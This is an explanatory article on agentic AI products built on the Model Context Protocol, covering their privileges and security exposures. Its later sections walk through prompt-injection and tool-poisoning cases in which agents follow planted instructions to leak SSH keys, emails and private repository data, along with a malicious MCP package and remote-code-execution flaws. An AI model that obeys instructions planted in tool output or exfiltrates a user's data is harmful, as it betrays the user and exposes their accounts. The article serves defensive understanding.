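# Agentic applications built on tool protocols: editor, terminal, pull-request, browser and desktop agents, their privileges and their security exposures

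## What is an agentic application, and what does a tool protocol do?

An agentic application is software in which a large language model, a program trained to continue text, carries out tasks by using tools. It may edit files, run commands, propose changes to a codebase, click through web pages or operate desktop programs. The model repeatedly issues a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, and receives the result, until the task is done. Tools add risks beyond the bad advice that a chatbot with no tools can give, since an agent with a command line can delete the user's files.

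Many of these products reach outside data and services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and handed to a fund under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. MCP defines how an application requests that another program run a tool and how the result is returned, but not what an agent may do to the machine and accounts it works with. That depends on the agent's privileges, meaning everything it is technically able to read, write, run or send, whatever the user asked for. These privileges differ greatly between products.

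### The agent loop

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug described in issue 412 of a project. (An issue is a report that users and developers file on a project's website.) The work then goes round a loop:

1. The host, which is the application the developer runs, sends the model the request together with a list of tools. Each entry in the list has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that sets out the arguments the tool takes.
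2. The model replies with a tool call instead of an answer. Here it would probably ask for the text of issue 412.
3. The host checks the call against its own rules, asks the user if those rules require it, and runs the tool.
4. The host adds the result to the conversation, usually as text, and sends the conversation back to the model.
5. The model makes its next call, perhaps to open a source file, then to change it, then to run the tests. The loop ends when the model writes an answer with no tool call in it, or when the host or the user stops it.

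The model only produces text. The host turns some of that text into actions, so step 3 is the natural place for a rule about what the agent may do. Step 4 adds the text of the issue, which a stranger may have written, to the same conversation as the developer's request. Failed calls also bring in outside text. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, recommends that applications pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct itself and try again.

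### Host, client and tool server

MCP covers the part of this loop in which the tool belongs to another program, called the tool server. The host creates one client, a small connecting component, for each server it uses, and the client carries messages between them. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) assigns the security work to the host, which controls the connections, enforces policies and handles the user's consent. A server receives only the information it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see inside other servers.

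That separation applies to the connections, but the host still gathers the results from every server into one conversation for the model. Text from one server can therefore influence the arguments the model writes for another.

If the issue tracker in the example has a tool server, the client's request looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
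    "name": "get_issue",
    "arguments": { "number": 412 },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The `jsonrpc` field gives the version of JSON-RPC, a general convention for asking another program to run a function. The `id` lets the client match the reply to the request. `method` gives the kind of operation (here, a tool call), `name` identifies the tool, and `arguments` holds the values the model chose. The `_meta` block states which version of MCP the request follows and which optional features the client supports (none here). A server must reject a request that lacks either of those entries, according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026). The client may also give its own name and version, but nobody verifies them, and the maintainers advise against relying on them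 for security decisions.

The reply repeats the `id` and carries the result, typically a block of text, with a flag that marks errors. These standard fields don't record why the model made the call, so a request prompted by the developer's instructions looks the same to the server as one prompted by a sentence buried in a web page.

### Built-in tools

Agents do much of their work without MCP, using built-in tools that ship inside the host and that the host runs directly. Claude Code, Anthropic's terminal agent, uses built-in tools to read files, edit them and run shell commands, even with no tool server connected. The model gets built-in and protocol tools in one list and calls them in the same way.

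Most of what a coding agent can do comes from its built-in tools, especially the shell, the program that accepts typed commands. Through the shell, an agent can install software, contact websites and publish code, using whatever programs and saved logins are already on the machine. If a developer disconnects every tool server, the agent can still do nearly anything the developer's own account can do, unless the host or the operating system prevents it. A company that audits only its MCP connections will therefore miss most of what its coding agents can reach. For a chat assistant with no shell, by contrast, the connected servers may account for almost everything it can do.

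### Local and remote servers

A local tool server is a process that the client starts on the user's own computer. The client and server exchange messages over standard input and output (stdio), the channels that an operating system gives every program, and the server takes any passwords or keys it needs from its environment. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* notes that client and server may well run with equivalent privileges, and that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". An ordinary operating system would let a server that reports the weather also read the user's letters and private keys.

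A remote server runs on somebody else's machine, and the client reaches it over HTTP. It cannot directly access the files on the user's laptop. It receives the arguments that the model writes, along with an access token, a string which proves that the user has granted access to some account. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) describes the present arrangement as built around a person approving access in a browser, which fits poorly with agents that run in the cloud while their user is away. The token's scope determines what the server can do. If the token covers every repository the developer owns, fetching one issue puts all of them within the server's reach. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore recommends starting with minimal access and widening it only when an operation needs more.

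A bad local server endangers the machine it runs on. It can also endanger an online account, since local servers often hold a token for an online service. With a bad remote server, the risk is to the account and any data the model sends to the server.

### What the protocol leaves to others

MCP does not confine anything. Its security policy makes whoever deploys a local server at reduced privilege responsible for enforcing the isolation, and warns that the stdio connection "is not a sandbox". A sandbox is a boundary, enforced by the operating system, a container or a virtual machine, that limits which files, processes or network addresses a program can use. As of mid-July 2026, MCP's best-practice guidance said that hosts "should" start local servers in a sandbox with few privileges by default, which in technical standards is a recommendation rather than a requirement. The specification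 also recommends that a person be able to refuse tool calls, but it does not prescribe how to ask for approval.

MCP shares this limitation with other protocols. A message format cannot control what a process does through the operating system, and HTTP does not confine web servers either. The greater risk is that buyers and developers read "supports MCP" as a claim about safety.

The 28 July 2026 revision of the specification, for example, removed one feature and deprecated another, both of which could be mistaken for a boundary.

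The revision removed sessions. Under the previous version, from November 2025, a client connecting over HTTP began with a handshake, and the server could then issue a session identifier for the client to repeat on every later request. Google (2026), which runs MCP servers in its cloud, explained that the identifier tied each client to the one copy of the server that held the session in memory. The revision dropped both the handshake and the identifier, mainly to help servers scale. Every request now stands alone, so any copy of the server can answer it. A server that has to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, now returns a handle, an ordinary string that the model passes back as an argument in the next call. On a server without user accounts, anyone who has the string can use it. The maintainers caution in the tools specification of Model Context Protocol that a handle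 is "a name, not a capability", and that a server with accounts should check on every call whether the caller may use it.

Before the release, SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* described the overhaul as shifting critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. That is about right for stored state, since server developers now have to protect their own handles. But the protocol was never responsible for securing files, processes or network access. Even under the old design, the official guidance forbade servers to use sessions to authenticate callers.

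Roots is the clearer case. It let a host tell a server which folders were in play. The list was only information, though a user could easily have taken it for a restriction. The revision deprecated Roots, so it remains available for at least twelve months, but new software should avoid it. *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the change, lists among its reasons that servers did not have to respect the list and that few applications had implemented the feature. However, the Model Context Protocol documentation for Python developers warns that a server's old direct request for the list fails on a connection that uses the new revision, because servers can no longer send their own requests to the client. They have to put the question inside a reply instead.

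The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification suggests instead naming the folder in a tool's arguments, in a resource address or in the server's configuration. But the model writes the tool's arguments, and a folder named there limits the server only if the server's own code checks it. A user who wants to keep an untrusted server out of a folder still needs file permissions or a sandbox.

The revision requires HTTP requests to carry the operation and the name of the tool in their headers, so a company's gateway can block a particular tool without reading the body of each message. Only calls to remote servers pass through the gateway, so it cannot block commands that an agent runs in its built-in shell.

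The release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month for the protocol's main development kits, which cover TypeScript, Python, Go and C#, and more than one billion total downloads each for the TypeScript and Python kits. Download counts overstate use because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly, and they don't measure the number of people or running servers. In the same announcement, the director of AI strategy at honeycomb.io, a company that sells software monitoring, gives a figure closer to actual use, saying that agents now make nearly 20% of the company's monthly interactive queries.

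### Injection, authority and exfiltration

Prompt injection happens when an agent reads material containing text that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the user. For example, a user asks an agent to compare hotels, and one of the reviews contains a line telling AI assistants to recommend a certain hotel. If the agent recommends that hotel because of the line, it has followed the reviewer's instruction.

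A program has ambient authority when it can use all the rights of the account it runs under, without naming which of them it needs. For example, a user may open a photo viewer to look at one holiday picture, but on most desktop systems the viewer could also open the user's tax returns. People tolerate this because a photo viewer does a fixed set of things. An agent with a shell has the same broad access, but what it does next depends on text it has just read.

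Exfiltration means sending private data to a place its owner did not choose. For example, an agent exfiltrates a customer's phone number if it pastes the number into a public answer on a company's forum. Exfiltration does not require a break-in, and the agent may be permitted to use the channel through which it sends the data.

Prompt injection is hard to rule out because a model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The host marks which parts are the product's instructions, the user's request and tool results. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the model follows them only because it learned to in training. Nothing in its architecture prevents a sentence in a tool result from affecting the next output as a user's sentence would.

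Databases once had a similar weakness: text typed into a web form could become part of a command. Programmers largely fixed it with parameterised queries, in which the database first receives a command with gaps in it, then fills the gaps with values that it never treats as commands. A language model has no equivalent place for text that it will never treat as a command. It has to read the issue to fix the bug, and whatever it reads can influence what it does.

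Even with better labels, an agent would still have to decide which instructions to follow, because users often want it to follow instructions that it finds in data. For example, an issue may say which function to change, and a project's setup file may list commands to run. Whether the agent should follow an instruction depends on what the user would have wanted, and the agent can't determine that from the instruction alone. Other people's instructions can also reach the agent without passing through a tool. Red Hat's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* raises the case of a legitimate user who submits a prompt that somebody else wrote.

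Model developers can train models to give tool results less weight, and hosts can add classifiers that look for suspicious text. Both can make attacks succeed less often, but neither gives the kind of guarantee a parameterised query gives, and an attacker who can try many times needs only one success. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) lists the failure to keep input and instructions apart among its twelve categories of threat.

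### Willison's three conditions

If injection cannot be ruled out, a sensible designer asks what an injected instruction could achieve. Simon Willison, the programmer who gave prompt injection its name in 2022, proposed a simple test in June 2025 under the name "the lethal trifecta". An agent is open to data theft when it combines:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text that an attacker could have written;
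- a way to communicate outward that could carry the data off.

With all three in place, an attacker's text can tell the agent to fetch the private data and send it away, using only privileges the agent already has. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack. For example, an agent that reads private mail and strangers' web pages but cannot send anything out may be fooled without leaking anything.

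The coding agent that went to fix issue 412 meets all three conditions of the test, because the codebase is private, a stranger may have written the issue, and the shell can reach the internet. Built-in tools supply two of these conditions, and the third requires only a way to read the issue, which the shell could also provide. In other setups, the conditions come from separate products that are each fairly harmless alone, as when a user connects a mail server and a web search tool to one assistant. No single vendor is well placed to notice that combination, because none of them put it together.

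An agent that can browse the web or post comments usually has an outward channel, even if nobody thinks of it as one. Opening a web page sends a request to whoever runs the site, and anyone can read a comment on a public project.

Willison's test is about data theft, so an agent can pass it and still be dangerous. An attacker who wants to delete a folder or insert a flaw into a program needs only an agent that reads untrusted content and has permission to write.

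## What kinds of product are there, and what sets them apart?

An agent's privileges come from how somebody has deployed it, and hardly at all from which model it uses. Four questions bring out most of the differences between products:

1. Where does the agent run? On the user's own computer, it starts out next to the user's files. On a remote machine, it has only what somebody copied there.
2. Whose credentials does it hold? Credentials are the passwords, keys and login tokens that open accounts. An agent may have a token for one repository, or it may share every login saved on a laptop.
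3. Whose text does it read? Any text that a stranger could have written may carry an injected instruction.
4. When does a person see an action? It may be before the action takes effect, while it happens or afterwards.

An editor agent works inside a code editor on the developer's machine, with the developer's account and saved logins. It reads the project and any issues and web pages the task calls for. The developer usually sees its edits as a diff, which marks added and removed lines, and may get a prompt before the agent runs a command.

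A terminal agent also runs on the developer's machine with the developer's logins, but the developer starts it from the command line and it works mainly through shell commands. The same program can run unattended inside a pipeline, the chain of automated steps that builds and tests software. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) describes coding agents as acting with the delegated privileges of either a user or a pipeline.

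A pull-request agent works on a copy of a repository on a remote machine and delivers a pull request, a proposed change that somebody has to accept before it joins the main code. The agent typically holds a token for the repository and any secrets the owner supplied. It reads the issue and comments behind the task, which may come from strangers. By the time a person reviews the code, the agent has already run its commands.

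A browser agent reads and operates web pages, often with the user's logins. Strangers wrote most of what it reads. The user can watch it work, and some products ask the user before making a payment or logging in.

A desktop agent works across the applications and files on a computer by controlling the screen, opening files directly or both. It can act through any account an open application is signed in to, and it reads whatever is on the screen or in the files it opens, including emails and documents from other people. Users can see its actions as they happen if they stay to watch.

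The table gives the typical reach of each category in late 2026. Users and administrators can widen or narrow nearly every cell.

| Category and current products | Code | Other files | Operating system | Network | Accounts | Usual point of human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor agent: Cursor, Copilot agent mode, Cline, the Claude Code and Codex extensions | Reads and edits the open project | Anything the developer's account can open, unless a sandbox prevents it | Runs commands as the developer | Shell commands, tool servers and, in some editors, a built-in browser | Logins saved on the machine | Before a command, if the host asks; after an edit, as a diff |
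| Terminal agent: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Copilot CLI | Reads and edits the folder it starts in | As for an editor agent | Runs commands and background processes as the developer | Shell commands and tool servers; off by default for commands in Codex | Logins saved on the machine, or those of a pipeline | Before a command, if the host asks; otherwise afterwards |
| Pull-request agent: Copilot's cloud agent, Codex cloud, Claude Code on the web, Cursor's cloud agents, Devin | Edits a copy and proposes the change | Only files on the remote machine | Runs commands on the remote machine | Often limited to listed addresses | A repository token and any secrets the owner supplies | After the work, before the code merges |
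| Browser agent: Perplexity Comet, the ChatGPT extension for Chrome, Claude Code connected to Chrome | Whatever the user can edit on a code-hosting site | Downloads and uploads | Little direct access | Any website | Every site the browser is signed in to | During the task; in some products before payments and logins |
| Desktop agent: the ChatGPT desktop app, Claude Cowork, Claude Code with computer use | Anything it can open in an editor | Folders the user shares, or whatever applications can open | Clicks and types in applications; some products also run commands | Through the applications | Every account an open application is signed in to | During the task; in some products before sensitive steps |

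### Do editor and terminal agents really differ?

Their privileges are nearly the same. According to *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), both kinds run the same agent loop and differ in their interface, their model and how the host mediates tool use. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents with operating systems and concluded that whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority by default.

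That slightly overstates the case for Codex. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, local commands have no network access by default, and a sandbox usually confines them to the current project. Li and colleagues take account of such sandboxes, but argue that they only set outer limits on the agent's authority, and that within those limits an injected instruction still has the same rights as the user's own.

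An editor gives the agent some extra information. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding agents, covers Cline, an extension to the editor VS Code. Cline can read the editor's list of type errors and build failures, and it runs commands in panels that the developer can watch. A terminal agent can't see that list, but it can run the compiler to get many of the same errors.

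People also seem to use the two differently. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions for moments when the agent departed from what the developer wanted. These failures were more frequent in editors (0.132 per turn, against 0.051 in terminals), but terminal sessions ran longer, with a median of five user turns against three. Terminal agents more often broke a constraint the developer had set (49.49% against 29.96%). In editors, 83.67% of failures affected only the code or the task, compared with 58.85% in terminals, where 31.03% affected the state of the project. The study attributes this to the wider range of work people give terminal agents, including deployment and calls to outside services. It compared sessions as they occurred, so it cannot show that moving a task from the terminal to the editor would make it safer.

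### One brand, several categories

The categories describe ways of deploying a product, and the best-known brands each cover several. Claude Code covers all five. Anthropic offers it in the terminal, as a code editor extension, as a desktop app and as a cloud service that keeps working after the user disconnects. It can also automate Chrome using the user's logged-in sessions and, on macOS, open applications and control the screen.

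Codex also comes in several versions, which OpenAI listed in June 2026 as terminal, editor, cloud and desktop. Only the desktop app offered browser use and computer use, so a developer who typed the same request into the terminal and the desktop app was using agents with different capabilities.

GitHub's Copilot has an agent mode for editors and a command-line version, and *The End of Code Review* (2026) describes how Copilot brings an agent into the pull-request workflow. Cursor began as an editor and now also has a terminal program and cloud agents. Recent versions of Cursor's editor contain a browser that the agent can operate, so a single window may fit two rows of the table.

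The device someone uses doesn't determine the product's category either. Anthropic's phone app can control a session in the cloud or one on the user's own computer. The two may look similar on the phone, but only the session on the computer runs where the user's files are stored.

A company that approves "Claude Code" or "Codex" therefore also needs to say which versions its staff may use and with which settings, because settings do not always carry over from one version to another. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) gives an example from cloud projects, in which one conversation coordinates many remote sessions. Those sessions load a repository's file of written instructions for the agent, but they ignore its list of tool servers and its settings file. If a team had put its permission rules in that settings file, the agent would still read the written instructions, but the rules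 would not apply. The handbook attributes most loss of control to confusing a layer that shapes what the agent intends with one that constrains what it does.

OpenAI's reorganisation in the summer of 2026 made its brand names even less informative. In July it launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, and put ordinary chat, Work and Codex into one desktop app. The app can use local files and applications directly and has its own browser, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. Users switch between Work and Codex with a toggle. Andrew Ambrosino, who leads the app at OpenAI, told Big Technology that the toggle "does not affect what this product can do", only the experience around it (*OpenAI's Plans For Its New ChatGPT Superapp*). By his account, someone who picks Work because it sounds less technical than Codex gets an equally powerful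 agent.

OpenAI also withdrew Atlas, the separate browser it had launched in October 2025. It set 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working, and directed users to the desktop app and a Chrome extension. The app's built-in browser keeps its own website logins, whereas the extension uses sessions the user has already signed in to. 9to5Mac reports that OpenAI recommends the extension for tasks that need an existing Chrome profile. If a user has never logged in to a bank through the app's browser, an agent working there has much less access to misuse than it would have through the extension.

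### One task in five places

Suppose a developer tells an agent to "upgrade this dependency and fix the failing test". A dependency is a package of other people's code that the project uses. The new version has renamed some functions, so a test fails, and the agent looks up the new names in the package's documentation. Somebody has planted a sentence there that tells AI tools to send any keys they can find to an outside address.

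The attacker in this example can edit the documentation but not the package. An attacker who controlled the package would not need to trick the model, because the project runs the package's code whenever it runs the tests. We also assume that the model follows the planted sentence, though in practice it may not.

In an editor, the agent can read the project, including any configuration files that contain keys, and without a sandbox it can read the developer's other files too. It can change the code, run the tests, and run the package manager, which downloads dependencies. It can send the keys out with a shell command or by opening a web address that contains them. The developer could stop this at an approval prompt, if the host shows one for that action. Reading the diff afterwards would reveal a suspicious change to the code, but not that a key was sent, because sending it doesn't change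 the code.

A terminal agent can read, change, run and send the same things, and the developer may be paying less attention. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes a developer who runs between three and eight Codex agents at once in a grid of terminals, most of them in the same folder. With Codex's default settings, a command that tried to send the keys would fail or trigger a permission request. But downloading the new version of the dependency also requires the network, so the developer expects such a request at about this point and may grant it without much thought. Cutting off the network might not keep the planted sentence out, because Codex can still search a store of results that OpenAI indexed earlier.

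A pull-request agent can read the repository, the issue and any documentation that its network rules let it fetch. It can change files on its own branch and run the tests on the remote machine. It cannot reach the developer's laptop. OpenAI runs Codex's cloud tasks in isolated containers to prevent this, and GitHub also restricts Copilot's remote agent. The agent can send only the keys that are on the remote machine. For Codex, OpenAI gives secrets to the scripts that prepare the container and removes them before the agent starts. If the owner turns on internet access for the agent, a list of permitted domains can limit where it sends data.

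A reviewer can still reject the pull request, which protects the main code but doesn't help if a key has already leaked. The review may not be thorough, because a dependency upgrade often changes hundreds of lines in a machine-generated list of package versions, and few people read those lines.

A browser agent could do this task on a code-hosting website, though it is an odd choice. It would change the version number in the site's editor and save the file, and many projects then run their tests automatically on the site's servers. It normally can't run commands on the laptop or search the disk for keys. However, it reads the planted sentence in a browser that may be signed in to the developer's mail, private repositories and cloud accounts, and it can send out what it finds in them by filling in a form or posting a comment. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Atlas Shuts Down Aug. 9*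 pointed to research in which malicious web content got browsing agents to expose credentials from logged-in accounts, and advised teams to give an agent only the accounts and pages that a task requires. The developer could step in while watching the agent work, or at a confirmation step if the product has one. An edit saved straight to the main code takes effect at once unless the project's rules require a review.

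A desktop agent could use an editor, a browser and a terminal side by side, as a person would. It could read anything those programs display, change the code and run any command it can type into the terminal. It could leak secret keys through the terminal or the browser, or paste them into the developer's own mail or chat program, where the message would appear to come from the developer. Somebody watching might notice the wrong window opening, but stopping the agent would not recall a message it had already sent.

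### Other ways to classify agents

The five categories suit questions about privilege. Other classifications answer different questions, and some leave out products that matter here.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used systems as they stood on 31 December 2025. They began with 95 candidates. A system had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, change things on a computer and handle general tasks, and it needed either a large public following or a major company behind it. They sorted the 30 by how people use them:

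- 12 were chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent, Manus and Claude Code;
- 5 were browser-based agents, such as Comet and Atlas, a group that also took in agents which operate phones and desktops;
- 13 were enterprise workflow agents, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, which businesses configure to automate their own processes.

The Index includes Claude Code because it can do general work by writing code, but excludes GitHub Copilot as a tool for coding only. The Index is therefore a poor guide to how coding agents differ. It does cover enterprise agents, most of which fit none of the five categories. An incoming email or a database change can trigger an enterprise agent with no user present, so it is often unclear who, if anyone, would see its actions.

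Staufer and colleagues rated each system's autonomy from level 1, where the user directs every step, to level 5, where the user only observes. Chat assistants were generally at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. Enterprise agents were at level 1 or 2 during design and often at levels 3 to 5 once running. Command-line agents asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, whereas browser agents that asked at all did so only for high-risk steps such as logins and payments. With two of the five browser agents, Comet and Browser Use, the user could not easily intervene until the agent had finished.

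The Index's strongest evidence is on what companies disclose. It has eight fields on safety and evaluation for each system, or 240 in all, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of them. Information was missing from 66% of the fields for enterprise agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. Claude Code was the only system with information in all eight. Public documents described sandboxing or a virtual machine for 9 of the 30 systems. Browser agents thus combined high autonomy with sparse public documentation on safety, which is concerning because they read text written by strangers while logged in to the user's accounts.

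A gap in the Index means that the researchers found nothing public, and the company may still have the safeguard. They did not test any product, and only four companies sent substantive comments on their entries. The list has also aged, as the fate of Atlas shows. Of the 30 systems, 20 supported MCP, so MCP support is little help in categorizing a product.

Security research on coding agents often uses a simpler division. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025) separates specialised agents that complete one kind of task automatically, such as SWE-agent and RepairAgent, from comprehensive platforms that work closely with a development environment, such as Cursor, Copilot, Cline and Claude Code. This helps readers judge how far a result applies, because a finding about a research system that repairs bugs in a fixed test environment may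 not hold for a product to which users connect their own tool servers. But the division groups agents of the same brand together even if one runs on a laptop and another in a locked-down container.

A company deciding how much oversight to require might prefer a risk score. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, define seven types of agent and rate each system on twelve dimensions, including the sensitivity of its data and whether people can undo its actions. One high rating is enough to put a system in the top tier of risk, so a long run of low ratings cannot average it away. For coding assistants they add four deployment models:

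- autocomplete in an editor, which only makes suggestions;
- an agent that changes files with approval;
- an agent that works through long tasks and may skip approvals;
- an agent connected to production systems.

The deployment models are more useful than the seven types, which overlap. For example, Claude Code with an MCP server attached is both a "coding assistant" and a "tool-using agent". The ratings also depend heavily on who assigns them. In the framework's illustration, agents that carry out commercial transactions get the lowest rating for authority to act, even though that rating means "read-only or advisory". Liu and colleagues call the scores illustrative and name subjective scoring as a main limitation.

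### How many people use them?

The largest recent figure comes from a vendor. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), published on 9 July, reported that more than 5 million people use Codex every week. More than 1 million of them use it for work other than software development, according to OpenAI figures reported by CFOtech Asia. Roughly a fifth of the users of a "coding agent" may therefore be using it on reports, spreadsheets and correspondence, which changes what private data it can read and who wrote the text it processes.

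Nobody can assign that total to one row of the table, because Codex runs in all of them. It is also the company's own count, and a count of weekly users counts someone who tries one small task the same as the developer with eight agents running. Adding several vendors' totals would count many people more than once. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* quotes another developer whose daily tools are Claude Code, Codex CLI and Codex Cloud, the last often started from a phone. This developer would be counted by two vendors and use products in at least two categories.

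Surveys of companies are broader but less precise. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from June and July 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. The survey is more than a year old, and "experimenting" could mean a single trial. Staufer and colleagues also caution that such reports are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. Neither the survey nor OpenAI's count separates browser and desktop agents from the rest, so neither shows which category exposes the most people.

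## What does a connected tool server add?

A connected tool server gives an agent more privileges and more text to read. The privileges come from the login the server holds. A database server lets the agent query the database, a GitHub server lets it do whatever the user's token permits, and a mail server lets it read and send the user's mail. The text includes whatever the tools return and the server's descriptions of its tools, which the host gives to the model before the model calls any of them.

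Two servers that are harmless alone can together meet Willison's three conditions for data theft. Suppose a sales manager connects two servers to a chat assistant. One looks up records in the company's customer database, which only staff can edit, and the other fetches public web pages.

| Connected servers | Private data | Text a stranger could have written | A way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
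| Customer database, read-only | Yes | No | No |
| Web page fetcher | No | Yes | Yes, by requesting a web address |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With both servers connected, a web page can contain instructions for the assistant to look up the largest customers and put their names in the next address it opens. When the assistant opens that address, whoever runs the site receives the names, even though neither server has a bug. The manager could avoid this by using the two servers in separate conversations, or by limiting the fetcher to sites the company has chosen.

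### Instructions in tool descriptions

A model decides when and how to use a tool by reading its description. Many hosts show the user only the tool's name or a short summary, so an attacker can hide instructions in the full description. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) called this tool poisoning and demonstrated it on Cursor.

In the first experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to their own server, which appeared only to add two numbers. Its description also contained instructions for the model, and the agent followed them. It read Cursor's list of tool servers, a file that often contains logins for other services, and the user's private SSH key, which proves the user's identity to other computers. It then sent both to the server in the arguments of the addition call. Cursor asked for approval, but its dialog didn't show the full arguments, so the user could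 not have seen the key.

The second experiment added a trusted mail server. The addition tool's description now contained false information about the mail tool, and the agent sent every email to the attacker's address, even when the user had named somebody else. The agent never had to call the malicious tool. The attack worked without breaching MCP's separation between servers, because the same model writes the calls to both.

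A server can also change a tool's description after the user has approved it, which Invariant Labs called a rug pull. Its researchers recommended that hosts show users the whole description and store a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does. The host could then refuse a tool whose description no longer matches the hash, but this doesn't detect a change in the server's code.

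Invariant Labs, which sells security tools for agents, reported two demonstrations on one product but did not report the number of attempts. The demonstrations prove that the attack was possible in spring 2025, but they do not measure how often it would work on a current model.

### Tokens that cover too much

A non-malicious server can also leak data if its token grants more access than the task needs. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) demonstrated this with GitHub's official server and Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus. The researchers set up an account with one public repository and several private ones, then posted an issue containing injected instructions in the public repository, as any stranger could have done. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the planted one, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in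 a pull request on the public repository. The leaked details included the names of private projects, the invented user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

The GitHub MCP server's code worked as designed. The server acts through the user's account, so it can reach any private data the account can (heise online, *Attack via GitHub MCP server*). Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* points out that this single server meets all three conditions for data theft. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server.

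A token limited to the public repository would have prevented this leak, because the agent could not have read the private ones. Invariant Labs considered such tokens too rigid for many tasks and proposed a rule, enforced outside the model, that limits an agent to one repository per session. This rule would also have stopped the leak, but it would hinder a developer whose change spans two repositories. Claude Desktop asked users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

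### Other people's code

Since a local server runs with the user's own rights, a malicious one can do harm without deceiving the model at all.

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. Somebody copied the code of its genuine MCP server and published it as `postmark-mcp` on npm, a public catalogue of JavaScript packages. According to the security company Koi, the first fifteen versions worked properly. The next one, 1.0.16, added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025.

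The server added the hidden recipient after the model wrote its call, so the model could not have noticed, and an approval prompt showing the full call would have looked normal. The copies left through the same mail service as the originals, so limiting the server to that service's network addresses would not have stopped them.

The publisher deleted the package after Koi got in touch, but installed copies kept working and leaking emails. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and that 3,000 to 15,000 emails leaked each day, based on 1,500 downloads a week and a guess that a fifth were in active use. ThaiCERT reports just over 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared, and some of those must have been clean versions, so Koi's estimate may well be too high. Postmark said it had never published its MCP server on npm before the incident. Anyone who checked the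 company's list of official tools before installing could have seen that the package wasn't on it.

Two flaws from the same year were in supporting software that many developers had installed for good reasons.

MCP Inspector is the official tool for testing MCP servers. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 27 June 2025) reported that the tool accepted requests without checking who sent them. If a developer visited a malicious web page while it was running, the page could run commands on the developer's computer. The flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 on the industry's standard severity scale. Anthropic fixed it in version 0.14.1 by requiring a secret token with each request and rejecting requests from unknown websites.

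The other flaw was in mcp-remote, a small program that lets hosts that support only local servers connect to remote ones. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025), published on 9 July, showed that a malicious remote server could use the flaw to run commands on the user's computer. An attacker on the same local network could also do this if the connection was unencrypted. On Windows the attacker had full control over the commands, while on macOS and Linux JFrog could start programs but had only limited control over their arguments. The flaw scored 9.6 for severity and affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and the maintainer fixed it in 0.1.16. A remote server normally has no direct access to the user's files, but a flaw in the connecting software on the user's side can give it that access.

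### The dispute over local commands

In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* claimed that the design of MCP has a critical vulnerability. To start a local server, MCP's official development kits run whatever command the application gives them. OX found applications that let outsiders write that command, for example through a settings page that needed no login. An outsider could then run any program on the machine.

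OX reported running commands on six live platforms. It also listed ten vulnerabilities in named products, though two share an identifier. It marked three as patched, six as reported and one as having only a warning. In Windsurf, an AI code editor, OX found that text from a web page could get the agent to add a server to its own settings, which the editor then started without asking. OX considers Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI vulnerable as well, but in its FAQ it names Windsurf as the only editor where the attack needed no action from the user.

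OX Security asked Anthropic to require developers to define the permitted commands in advance, or at least to set a flag acknowledging that arbitrary commands are dangerous. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. OX says Anthropic regards the present design as a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking input. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, from bdtechtalks, describes similar replies from Microsoft and from LangChain, which makes a popular toolkit for building agents. Their main argument was that a universal standard should not restrict which programs developers can start.

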